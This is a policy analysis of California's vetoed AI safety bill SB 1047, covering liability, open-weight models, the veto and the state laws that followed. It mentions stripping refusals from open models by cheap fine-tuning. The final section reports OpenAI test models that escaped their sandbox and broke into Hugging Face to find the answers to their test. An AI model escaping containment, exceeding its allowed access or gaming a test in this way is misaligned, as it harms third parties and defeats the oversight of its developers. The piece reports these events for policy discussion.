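In its July letter, Anthropic argues for developer liability by comparing AI models with laptops. If a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, courts rightly don't blame the manufacturer, which has no realistic way to prevent it. AI developers can train a model to refuse to help, so Anthropic thinks they have a duty to investigate catastrophic uses and take reasonable steps to prevent them. This distinction is good for a model that runs on the developer's own computers, but weaker for an open-weight model, because a user can remove the refusals, which leaves the developer with about as much control as the laptop maker.

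The economic argument for liability is that a company takes more care if it has to pay for the damage it causes. This argument works well for ordinary accidents but fails when the damage exceeds everything the company owns. For example, a company worth $20 billion with a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe creates an expected harm of $10 billion. But the company can lose at most $20 billion, so its own expected loss is $200 million, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on eliminating the risk.

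Gabriel Weil, a law professor, wants stronger liability than SB 1047 offered. His *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (February 2024) faults current law for requiring victims to prove negligence and for rarely letting courts award punitive damages. He proposes strict liability, under which the developer pays for the harm even if it was careful. His *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, which the law already treats as abnormally dangerous. Broader punitive damages could help with the trillion-dollar problem. If a company's carelessness caused a $10 million accident that might easily have been far worse, a court could make the company pay for some of the risk it had taken.

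The final text of SB 1047 kept negligence as the standard and left the existing limits on punitive damages in place, although Weil had asked for changes to both.

Ramakrishnan defends a negligence standard because much of a model's benefit goes to people who never pay the developer. Imagine a model that would do $1 billion of good for the public, earn its developer $200 million, and lead to $300 million of expected harm through misuse that no reasonable precaution would prevent. Society would gain from the release, but under strict liability the developer would lose $100 million and so would not release the model. Under negligence, it would take reasonable care and release it. The example assumes that someone can estimate the harm. If the expected harm might be $300 million or $30 billion, strict liability has the advantage of making the developer, which knows the most about the model, risk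 its own money on its estimate.

Ramakrishnan also thinks liability on its own can backfire. A company that investigates a danger creates documents that victims can later use against it, so the threat of lawsuits may discourage it from looking. Anthropic's deterrence model is more vulnerable to this problem than SB 1047 was, because the bill required developers to test their models and record the results. An auditor was supposed to catch poor testing, but the developer chose and paid the auditor. Ramakrishnan concludes that the country urgently needs regulation before harm occurs, with government bodies or neutral experts checking the developers' work.

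There is little direct evidence on how well legal measures would prevent a catastrophe. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) called their effectiveness uncertain and used a structured survey of 24 experts to identify the most promising ones.

### Misuse, vagueness and open weights

CalChamber (2024) argued in April that liability should rest with the user who intended the harm, because a developer cannot foresee every misuse, let alone block it. This criticism had some merit against the spring draft, but the final text asked for reasonable care, which has never required anyone to foresee everything. The user and the developer can also both be at fault. Someone who hands a dangerous object to an obviously dangerous person can be negligent even though the other person commits the crime, and Ramakrishnan expects the law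 to treat carelessly giving access to highly dangerous models similarly.

The complaint that the standard was vague is harder to answer. The Senate committee's staff, who mostly defended the bill, thought "reasonable" appeared in so many of its definitions and standards that it might be hard to interpret. The Columbia Journalism Review pointed out that the bill never defined "unreasonable risk". Drivers and doctors also have a vague duty of care, but they can learn what it means from many decades of court decisions and professional customs. AI developers had a handful of company policies, all less than a year old.

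Still, the bill was clearer than the law it would have supplemented, which gave developers the same vague standard and no list of factors. The vagueness was mainly a problem in the ban on release, because a developer would have had to decide in advance what was reasonable, whereas a jury decides after an accident, with the facts in front of it. A cautious company might have held back a useful model for fear of an injunction. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener in early August that the bill would hinder innovation and investment, and this uncertainty is one way it could have done so.

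Open-weight models raised a separate problem because a developer cannot recall them. CalChamber said that the shutdown requirement and liability for uses beyond a developer's control would impede open-source releases. The objection to the shutdown requirement no longer applied by the summer. Under the final text, a developer had to be able to shut down only the copies it controlled, and the Assembly committee's staff assured programmers that downloaded models would "not contain an immutable kill switch."

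The developer would still have been liable for downstream uses, even if it had given the model away. Choi, a law professor, compares free software to donated food. Under the common law, giving food away does not change the donor's liability, although legislatures have since given donors limited protection. A legislature could do the same for open-weight models. SB 1047 gave generous protection to people who adapted such models, but no special exemption to the original developers.

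The bill applied the same test to open and closed models, but an open release was harder to justify. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) explains that if a model has dangerous abilities but reliably refuses to use them, a developer may be able to offer it safely through its own website. Publishing the weights would be unsafe, because users can strip out the refusals. The safety of an open release therefore depends on how the model performs without its safeguards. Meta publicly described its weapons testing for Llama 3.1 405B in one sentence, which did not make clear whether the testers had removed the safeguards. DeepSeek-V3's model card had no safety evaluation.

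Bowen and colleagues note that SB 1047 did not explicitly require tests both with and without safeguards. But it came close for open models. The protocol had to describe in detail how the tests assessed "post-training modifications", which the bill defined to include removing safeguards.

### A stranger with $5,000

Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a covered model that cost $100 million to train. A stranger downloads it, spends $5,000 on fine-tuning to remove its refusals, and uses it to write and run an attack that knocks out part of California's power grid and causes $600 million in damage.

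The stranger has committed a crime and owes the full $600 million, but can't pay it. SB 1047 would not have treated him as a developer, because he spent far less than $10 million on fine-tuning.

The original developer's liability would have depended first on whether its model had "materially enabled" the attack. Because of the drafting slip in the definition of a derivative, the attorney general could not have relied on the altered copy and would have had to argue that the original model enabled the attack. That should have been possible, since nearly all of the copy's ability came from the original training. According to Calvin, the developer would not have been liable if the attacker could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. The developer could also have argued that the attacker used only information that an ordinary person could have found elsewhere.

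If the model did enable the attack, the developer's liability under the bill would have depended on what it did before it published the weights. If it had removed the safeguards itself, asked skilled testers to attack a simulated grid with the model, and seen them fail, it probably would have taken reasonable care despite being wrong, and the attorney general would have lost. Under Weil's strict liability, it would have had to pay anyway. If it had tested only the version that refuses, it would have had a hard time defending itself, because strangers can remove refusals so cheaply. If its tests had shown that the model could enable such an attack and it had published the weights anyway, it would have violated the ban on release.

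In either of the last two cases, the attorney general could have sought a fine of up to $10 million for a first violation, and damages many times larger. A court could have ordered the developer not to publish its next model, but it could not have retrieved the copies of this one.

If the stranger instead fine-tunes the model through the developer's own paid service, the developer can inspect his training data, notice what he is asking for and close his account. It has more chances to prevent the attack and more ways to be negligent, since ignoring clear warnings would count against it even if its testing before release had been excellent.

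Without SB 1047, the power company could still sue the developer of the open model for negligence. The developer would reply that the stranger's crime caused the damage, not the release of the model. Courts are less willing to accept that defence when the crime was foreseeable, and AI companies have been publicly predicting this kind of attack for years. The power company would still have to find out what the developer had tested, and the developer might not have kept the results. Businesses that lost money in the blackout but suffered no physical damage might recover nothing.

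## Should a legislature act before harm has been shown?

Negligence law mostly deals with injuries that have already happened, but Wiener's sixth premise was that a legislature should make rules to prevent AI catastrophes before the first one occurs. In 2024, people's views on SB 1047 depended more on this premise than on whether they believed in scaling. OpenAI, which had bet on ever larger training runs, opposed the bill, while Gary Marcus, who expected scaling to stall, supported it.

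### The case for acting early

Some harms, and some of the decisions that lead to them, can't be undone. In *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, Bengio (2024) described an open-weight model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child pornography. This broke the developer's terms of use, but the model was already public and, as Bengio wrote, "we can never go back".

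Supporters also thought legislatures were too slow to wait for a disaster. SB 1047 took a year to go from Wiener's first outline to the governor, and its audits would not have begun until 2026. If California had started only after a serious attack, developers would probably have released several more generations of models before any rule applied. Representative Zoe Lofgren objected that the standards the bill relied on did not exist yet. Wiener answered in his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* that a legislature insisting on complete clarity would "never enact any legislation at all".

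A startup founder argued in the Los Angeles Times (2024) that another law against misuse would add little because cyberattacks and bioweapons were already illegal. In the founder's view, a way to prevent the harm was still missing.

The best-known statement of this position was an August 2024 letter from four professors, including the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) admitted that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain. But they thought the risks were "probable and significant enough" to justify testing, especially since the bill required so little. Developers would assess their own risks and would not need a licence or government permission.

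Whether early action is worthwhile depends on which costs one counts. The table applies the negligence formula to SB 1047 itself, using made-up costs, to show how much the bill would have had to reduce the yearly chance of a catastrophe to be worth passing.

| Yearly cost of the bill | To prevent a $500 million attack | To prevent a $1 trillion pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million (tests, audits and paperwork) | 20 percentage points | 0.01 points |
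| $5.1 billion (the same, plus $5 billion of lost innovation) | Impossible | 0.51 points |

If the bill's only burden were paperwork, it would be worth passing even for someone who thought a pandemic caused with AI's help was very unlikely. If it also slowed the industry, its supporters would need to believe both that the danger was substantial and that the bill would noticeably reduce it. Most of the argument over acting early was therefore about whether the bill would slow the industry, and nobody had a good estimate of how much innovation it would prevent.

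Bengio and colleagues also argued that if the risks were really science fiction, as sceptics claimed, companies "should have no issue with being held accountable" for mitigating them. This holds for damages, which a company would pay only after a disaster, but even if the danger were imaginary, companies would have to pay for audits, and nervous ones might hold back useful models.

They also predicted that rejecting the bill would look like a mistake "within a year", when more capable models came out. The precautions that Anthropic and OpenAI adopted in mid-2025 show that the warnings became more serious in that time. But no catastrophe happened, although a year was long enough for one.

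### Hypothetical risks and missing standards

Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, complained in her August 7 letter that SB 1047 was aimed at "hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored demonstrable ones such as misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes. Wiener replied that the bill was about "very tangible" threats, such as new pathogens and attacks on the power grid, rather than "Terminator" scenarios.

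He was right that the bill did not depend on anyone believing in human extinction. But a pathogen designed with AI was also hypothetical in the summer of 2024, as were all the other harms in the bill. A better reply would have been that safety law normally covers harms that have not yet happened. Regulators inspect nuclear reactors without waiting for a meltdown. They can, however, calculate how a reactor might fail, and in 2024 nobody could do that for a language model.

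Opponents also argued, more practically, that early rules can lock in bad methods. Lofgren and Eshoo called AI safety "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge" and said that the benchmarks and evaluations the bill depended on were significantly underdeveloped. A Meta executive wrote to Wiener that the bill created "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Wiener pointed to draft guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes technical standards, and to safety commitments companies had made at a summit in Seoul. He thought a law that referred to best practices would improve as the practices did.

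This answer was reasonable for the testing duty, because a company can run today's imperfect tests and better ones next year. It was weaker for the ban on release, because the ban could block a product based on a test that later turned out to be poor.

Lofgren and Eshoo also tried to show that the science was against the bill. They wrote in a footnote that "rigorous statistical analysis" had debunked a report of emergent capabilities and "sparks of artificial general intelligence", citing the paper on emergent abilities by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo. That paper did not examine the "sparks" claim, which came from a study by Microsoft researchers. It also found that abilities improve smoothly, which tends to support Wiener's first premise.

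### Present harms, open models and innovation

In a Fortune op-ed published on August 6, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li (2024) wrote that she was most alarmed by the bill's failure to address bias and deepfakes. The legislature was addressing such present harms in other bills, though the worry that distant harms would crowd them out was sensible. Wiener told Lofgren that the session had begun with more than 50 AI bills, that about 30 were still alive, and that several of them dealt with deepfakes, election disinformation or automated discrimination. He added that some of the companies that opposed SB 1047 were opposing those other bills too. Newsom later signed 17 AI bills, according to a lobbyist quoted in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024).

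Marcus had a better version of the same worry in *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*. He feared that legislators who passed SB 1047 would congratulate themselves on having taken care of AI and then neglect everything else.

Li's other main argument was that the bill would cripple open-source development and academic research. Part of her objection was to a "kill switch", but the bill did not require one for copies outside the developer's control. She also conceded that academic models fell below the threshold, but argued that the bill would cover them if governments gave universities the funding she thought they should have. A university that could spend $100 million on computing for one model could presumably afford to test it. She did have a point that the bill could affect universities indirectly, since they study open-weight models that large companies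 pay to train and would lose out if Meta stopped publishing them.

Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, told Roll Call that the bill was like saying "you should never produce the raw materials" for something dangerous. Lofgren and Eshoo worried that developers would move to closed models, which outsiders can't inspect. They also argued that the bill would not work, because someone in another state could publish an open model and Californians could download it. Wiener replied that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based. It would therefore cover Meta, but not a foreign laboratory that does no business in the state.

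In a letter to Newsom, eight California Democrats in the House, including Lofgren and Eshoo, warned of "unnecessary risks for California's economy with very little public safety benefit". Lofgren had also predicted that companies would leave. Wiener answered that people had made the same prediction about the state's privacy law and been wrong, and that leaving would not help a company that still wanted Californian customers. Newsom vetoed the bill, so neither side's prediction was tested.

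### Which premise did each side dispute?

Few participants argued that larger models would not become more capable. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, came closest. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported that about 120 current and former employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", and that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for them. LeCun replied that many of the bill's supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do. He blamed inexperience and "wild overestimates of their employer's lead", according to VentureBeat.

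The employees may well have been overexcited about their own products, but some of them were contradicting their employers in public, which was unlikely to help sell those products or advance their careers. They have turned out to be closer to the truth than LeCun about the speed of progress. The laboratory trials of 2025 gave LeCun's side some support on the separate question of how close the risks were.

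Li criticised the threshold as arbitrary and thought it would restrict innovation without protecting anyone. She did not discuss whether a model might help someone build a weapon. In *Dear Fei-Fei*, Marcus complained that she said she favoured AI governance but offered no proposal for dealing with mass-casualty risks.

Developer liability had the most opponents. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Coursera and teaches at Stanford, compared AI to an electric motor in TIME's *The Problem With California's AI Bill* (2024). A motor's maker can't guarantee whether it will go into a blender or a guided bomb, so he thought legislators should regulate applications. In an interview published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), its partner Anjney Midha said he wanted rules for "specific high-risk applications and malicious end users". A coalition that wrote to Newsom in August said the bill's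 fundamental problem was that it "regulates model development instead of misuse" (NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024)).

Ng's comparison works for most uses of AI, which is why most AI laws regulate applications, but it fits the harms in SB 1047 badly. Inspectors can examine an application that is sold as a product, such as a blender, but nobody will submit a bioweapon for approval. Anthropic's point about laptops also applies to motors, since nobody can build a motor that can't be used in a bomb.

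OpenAI (2024) told Wiener that it supported some of the bill's aims, above all its focus on developing and deploying frontier systems safely. It argued that chemical, biological and nuclear risks were matters of national security, and that federal agencies had the expertise to manage them while states did not. It did not call the risks hypothetical, but it thought states should stick to subjects such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

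Wiener replied that OpenAI did not criticise "a single provision of the bill" (Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024)). That was a slight exaggeration, because OpenAI did object to letting state agencies enforce safety protocols, though it said almost nothing against the protocols themselves.

Federal regulation probably would have been better, and many of the bill's supporters said so. Bengio preferred it but thought Congress was gridlocked. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wrote that SB 1047 was premature and would duplicate federal efforts. But those efforts were largely voluntary commitments, bills that had not passed and Biden's executive order, so in practice asking for federal action meant waiting. Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk backs California's AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*, noted in August that the next president could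 easily undo the executive order, and President Trump did so five months later.

Elon Musk described the bill as "a tough call" but supported it, citing the risk to the public. His company xAI had just opened the Memphis computing cluster where it would train Grok-3, so the law would have applied to it. Marcus said the August amendments had broken his heart. Like many others, he wrongly claimed that they left the state unable to act before a disaster. He still supported the bill because it protected whistleblowers, might make companies think harder about safety, and would show that the industry could be beaten.

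| Participant | Position | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio, Hinton, Lessig and Russell | For | Next-generation models may be dangerous, and testing is a cheap precaution |
| Employees of AI companies | For | Severe risks may come soon, and companies are able to test for them |
| Elon Musk | For | AI is a potential risk to the public, like other regulated products |
| Gary Marcus | For | Companies need a deterrent, whether or not scaling continues |
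| Yann LeCun | Against | Supporters overestimate near-term AI, and open source would suffer |
| Fei-Fei Li | Against | The threshold is arbitrary and developers can't foresee every use |
| Andrew Ng | Against | Laws should regulate applications, and the harms are hypothetical |
| Meta | Against | Standards don't exist, and developers would answer for other people's uses |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Against | Laws should target malicious users and high-risk applications |
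| Lofgren, Eshoo and six other House members | Against | The evidence is too weak, and the subject is federal |
| Nancy Pelosi | Against | The bill would stifle innovation |
| OpenAI | Against | The subject is federal |

Several of these people had something at stake. Li had founded World Labs, a startup that had raised $230 million (Fortune, 2024) and had Andreessen Horowitz as an investor. Wiener's office had helped arrange Bengio's op-ed, as Fortune disclosed at the bottom of the piece. Neither fact makes the arguments wrong, but the exchange between Li and Bengio was not simply a debate between two disinterested scientists.

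### What the polls asked

Both sides also claimed to have the public behind them. After the veto, the bill's co-sponsors listed "77% of California voters" among its supporters in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), without giving the question those voters were asked. The number matches a David Binder Research poll for the Center for AI Safety, which asked about a proposal to require companies to test AI models for safety risks. Testing was the most popular part of SB 1047, and many of the bill's opponents also favoured it.

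The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that supports regulation, ran three polls of Californians. The last, in late August 2024, described SB 1047 as a law that would require companies developing advanced AI to conduct safety tests, and would make them liable if their models caused catastrophic harm and they had not taken appropriate precautions. Seventy percent of respondents supported it. The description was a fair summary of the bill's purpose, but it left out any possible drawbacks and asked about precautions in terms that few people would oppose.

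By contrast, a poll commissioned by the California Chamber of Commerce found 28% in favour of the bill and 46% against. Its question was clearly the least accurate of the three. The pollsters told respondents that the bill would create a state agency to determine how AI models could be developed. They also warned of fines of tens of millions of dollars for small startups that disobeyed state bureaucrats, and of companies taking jobs out of California. The legislature dropped the new agency in August, and hardly any small startup could have afforded to train a covered model.

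Most respondents had probably never heard of SB 1047, so each poll mainly measured how people reacted to a paragraph about it. The results show that Californians liked the idea of safety tests, but not how many would have accepted slower innovation in return, which was the main point of disagreement.

Senator Scott Wiener's office also cited a survey in which 70% of AI researchers wanted safety research to have higher priority. The survey shows concern among researchers, but someone can want more safety research and still oppose this bill, as Li and Ng did.

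### Newsom's veto message

On September 29, Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill in a three-page message, but he wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and disagreed with those who said there was no problem to solve. He also accepted that California might have to act alone if Congress did not. He wrote that safety protocols "must be adopted" and that bad actors should face severe and enforceable consequences.

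He objected that SB 1047 was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities." He did not define the phrase, but it most naturally means a study, based on measurements, of how AI abilities have changed and where they are heading.

Test results, near misses and capability trends can all show that a danger is growing before anyone dies from it. A governor could therefore consistently say that he would act before a catastrophe if he had such evidence, and that he had not yet seen enough of it.

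The bill's supporters had left it open to Governor Newsom's criticism that it lacked an empirical basis. They had good data on the growth of training compute and decent data on average performance. On dangerous abilities, which mattered most, they relied on expert opinion and press reports, while the two controlled studies of 2024 had found no statistically significant effect. Wiener responded that the bill was "crafted by some of the leading AI minds on the planet" and that any suggestion it lacked an empirical basis was "patently absurd". This was an appeal to authority, and citing a specific result would have been a better reply.

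However, Newsom did not address the fact that most of the evidence he wanted could come only from the companies, which decide what to test and what to publish. SB 1047, which he rejected for lack of evidence, would have produced some of it through its testing, audit and reporting duties. He could have asked the legislature for a version with only those duties, but he did not propose one in his veto message. Wiener said he would have welcomed the governor's input while there was still time to change the bill.

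Newsom also wrote that the bill ignored whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments", made critical decisions or used sensitive data. This is a good test for AI that screens loan applications or reads X-rays. It would mislead a regulator about the harms in SB 1047, because someone planning an attack could get help from an ordinary chatbot at home. Newsom further objected that the bill applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. The developer's duties did apply to the whole model, but they concerned critical harms rather than its performance on ordinary tasks such as writing emails.

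Wiener mocked Newsom's veto message for claiming that the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". But a badly aimed rule can do both, by missing dangerous small models and burdening harmless large ones, which is roughly what Newsom alleged. Zvi Mowshowitz went through the message line by line and objected to how it described the bill's duties. He thought most of the "safeguards and policies" amounted to having a safety policy, telling people what it was and following it.

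Newsom may have had reasons for the veto that he left out of his message. He opened his argument by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and his own party's leaders in Congress were pressuring him. Lofgren praised the veto and repeated that rules should rest on "empirical data" (House Science Committee Democrats (2024)). Marc Andreessen thanked the governor for choosing growth over "safetyism, doomerism, and decline", although the message also supported safety protocols.

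### The working group's report

When he vetoed the bill, Newsom announced that Li and other experts would help the state develop guardrails for generative AI. Their work was to include the trajectory analysis he had found missing, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Li led the group with Jennifer Tour Chayes, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court who ran the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They published a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in March 2025 and the final version in June.

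In its report, the group declined to judge particular bills, but on the main question it came closer to Wiener than to Lofgren. Supporters of SB 1047 had reason to expect less, because one of the group's three leaders had campaigned against the bill and the governor who appointed them had just vetoed it. The group warned that, without proper safeguards, powerful AI could cause severe and possibly irreversible harm. It also concluded that, even in the three months since the draft, evidence had grown that models contribute to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and that developers might lose control of their models.

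As evidence, the group accepted not only observed harm but also simulations, adversarial testing (in which experts try to make a system misbehave) and the history of other technologies. It pointed out that nobody has to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that one would do great damage. This analogy slightly favors the pessimists, because physicists understand how a bomb works far better than anyone understands what a model will do. But the general point is sound, and it rebuts the simplest argument for waiting, that no AI catastrophe has happened yet.

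The group used tobacco to warn against acting too late. Cigarette companies knew about the health risks long before the public did, and regulation came late partly because the companies controlled the information. So the group's main recommendation was transparency. It wanted developers to disclose more about their safety practices and testing, outside researchers to have legal protection when they examine models, employees to be able to report dangers, and the state to collect incident reports.

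On thresholds, it described a company's size as generally a poor test by itself, because a small firm can build a powerful model. It preferred training compute to other measures of cost, as a first filter to use with other measures. It was more favourable to compute thresholds than Li's op-ed or the veto message.

SB 1047 had versions of most of the group's transparency measures, including published protocols, whistleblower protections, outside reviews and incident reports. The group did not recommend the bill's more coercive parts, such as a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, or fines tied to the cost of training. Its report therefore suggests that about half of what Newsom vetoed was already justified, but it doesn't show that he was wrong to veto the bill as written.

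### Evidence first, or rules that produce evidence?

The leaders of the working group co-wrote *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2025), which appeared in the journal *Science* that July. The paper argued that scientific understanding should inform policy, and that policy should speed up the production of evidence. It called on governments to encourage testing before release, require more disclosure, protect independent researchers and monitor harm once models are in use. It also raised the concern that policy would otherwise follow hype, a word that fairly describes some of the material that surrounded SB 1047.

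Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell had warned about this approach earlier in 2025, in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They agreed that evidence is irreplaceable, but argued that demanding too much of it leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. Evidence accumulates fastest on common, easily measured harms and is scarcest on unprecedented ones. Companies also hold much of the evidence and have an interest in what becomes public. The tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s both called for more research to delay regulation.

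The comparison with tobacco companies is uncomfortable for Newsom and Lofgren, but the cases differ. The companies disputed repeated findings that smoking killed people. In September 2024 there were no comparable findings about AI and weapons to dispute, so people who asked for evidence may simply have wanted it. The comparison gets stronger if someone keeps asking for evidence after it has arrived, or opposes the rules that would produce it.

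Casper and colleagues proposed starting with rules that gather evidence. They distinguished rules about process, which make companies document, test and report, from rules about substance, which limit what companies may build or release. A legislature needs much less evidence to justify process rules, because they cost less and help it learn whether it needs substantive ones. The two papers agree on most of this, although their titles suggest a quarrel. The disagreement is mainly over whether to worry more about a government that regulates on the basis of hype or one that delays regulation indefinitely.

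SB 1047 banned the release of certain models and also required testing, record-keeping and incident reports. Newsom's complaint about missing evidence was a reasonable objection to the ban, which could have kept a useful model off the market, but a poor one to the other requirements, which the state needed all the more because it knew so little.

None of the opponents who asked for better evidence said how much would be enough. Newsom did not name a test result that would have persuaded him to sign, and Lofgren did not say what data would have satisfied her. By 2026 this was a practical problem, because the two biology trials with novices supported different conclusions. A legislator who had promised to act on the evidence could have cited the computer-based trial to support a ban on dangerous releases, or the laboratory trial to oppose one.

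## The laws that followed and the OpenAI incident of July 2026

A year after the veto, California enacted a narrower bill by the same senator, and New York and Illinois eventually adopted close copies of it. All three laws kept SB 1047's figure of 10^26 operations and its focus on catastrophe. They left out its duty of reasonable care, its ban on risky releases and its shutdown requirement. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, and California officials concluded that the state's new law did not require OpenAI to report the break-in.

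### SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records final votes of 59–7 in the Assembly, where SB 1047 had drawn 16 votes against it, and 29–8 in the Senate. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), begins its account of the bill with the veto and the working group that Newsom then convened. The Center for AI Safety called SB 53 a "weaker sequel" in AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*.

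SB 53 applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The count includes any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that a developer adds to an existing model, so a company that keeps training someone else's smaller model has to count the original run too. SB 1047 had left this unclear.

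SB 53 has no $100 million cost test. Its heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. A startup that spends a huge amount on a training run but sells very little has lighter duties. It must publish basic facts about each model and report serious incidents, but the section on penalties names only large developers.

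A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it tests for catastrophic risk, how it responds to the results, and how it manages the models its own staff use. About every three months, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The developer must follow its own framework or face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But the law sets no standard for how rigorous the tests must be, so a company that promises less has fewer commitments it can be penalized for breaking. Anthropic proposed a similar approach in July 2024, but it also wanted developers with poor protocols to share liability for any resulting catastrophe.

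The duty of care remains only in the legislature's findings, which say that safety depends partly on developers "taking due care", but no section of the law requires them to do so. The legislature also conceded in the findings, as critics of compute thresholds had argued, that models from smaller companies or models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

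SB 53 replaced the vague "mass casualties" with a number, defining a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Losses from thousands of separate frauds would therefore not add up to a catastrophe. The law also added a model "evading the control" of its developer or user to the ways a catastrophe could happen. Cyberattacks no longer have to target critical infrastructure to be covered, but the model must carry them out without meaningful human oversight, which SB 1047 did not require. A person who attacked the power grid using a model's instructions would therefore fall outside that provision.

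### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, in a form much closer to SB 1047. That version covered models above both 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, after negotiating changes that lawmakers passed the following March. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

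The amendment adopted California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation can now cost a developer at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million. The final version also dropped the audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts, MultiState notes. Unlike either California bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* bars a large developer from operating a frontier model in the state until it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs.

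Illinois went further on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 and made it the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the audits begin in 2028. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, as it would have under SB 1047, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its own framework and the law's disclosure rules. This is narrower than judging whether the developer took reasonable care, which had been Anthropic's main worry about SB 1047's audits.

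California came close to requiring audits as well. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the mid-2025 version of SB 53 would have required them every year from 2030, but the legislature removed the requirement before the final vote.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, amended) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
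| Company size for the main duties | No test | Revenue over $500 million | Revenue over $500 million | Revenue over $500 million |
| Harm | Mass casualties or $500 million | Over 50 dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion | Same as California | Same as California |
| Reasonable care and ban on risky releases | Yes | No | No | No |
| Shutdown capability | Yes | No | No | No |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |
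| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Whistleblower protection | All employees and contractors | Employees who work on these risks | No | Employees who work on these risks |

None of the three laws gives victims a new right to sue. New York's and Illinois's expressly rule it out, while California's has no such clause but lets only the attorney general seek penalties, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes. All three leave existing law unchanged, so victims can still bring the ordinary negligence claims they could have brought in 2024.

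Three legislatures thus accepted most of the scaling argument. They agreed that the largest models may bring catastrophic risks, that a compute threshold is a workable way to identify those models, and that the state should not wait for a disaster before demanding information. They rejected SB 1047's conclusion about liability. SB 1047 would also have let a California agency change the compute threshold itself. Changing it now requires new legislation, though the state's Department of Technology will recommend changes to the definitions each year, starting by January 2027.

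### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and datasets, announced on July 16, 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said its models were responsible. OpenAI had deliberately reduced their safeguards while measuring how well they could hack, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and what OpenAI called "an even more capable pre-release model."

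The test environment was supposed to have no access to the open internet. The models escaped and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to their test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

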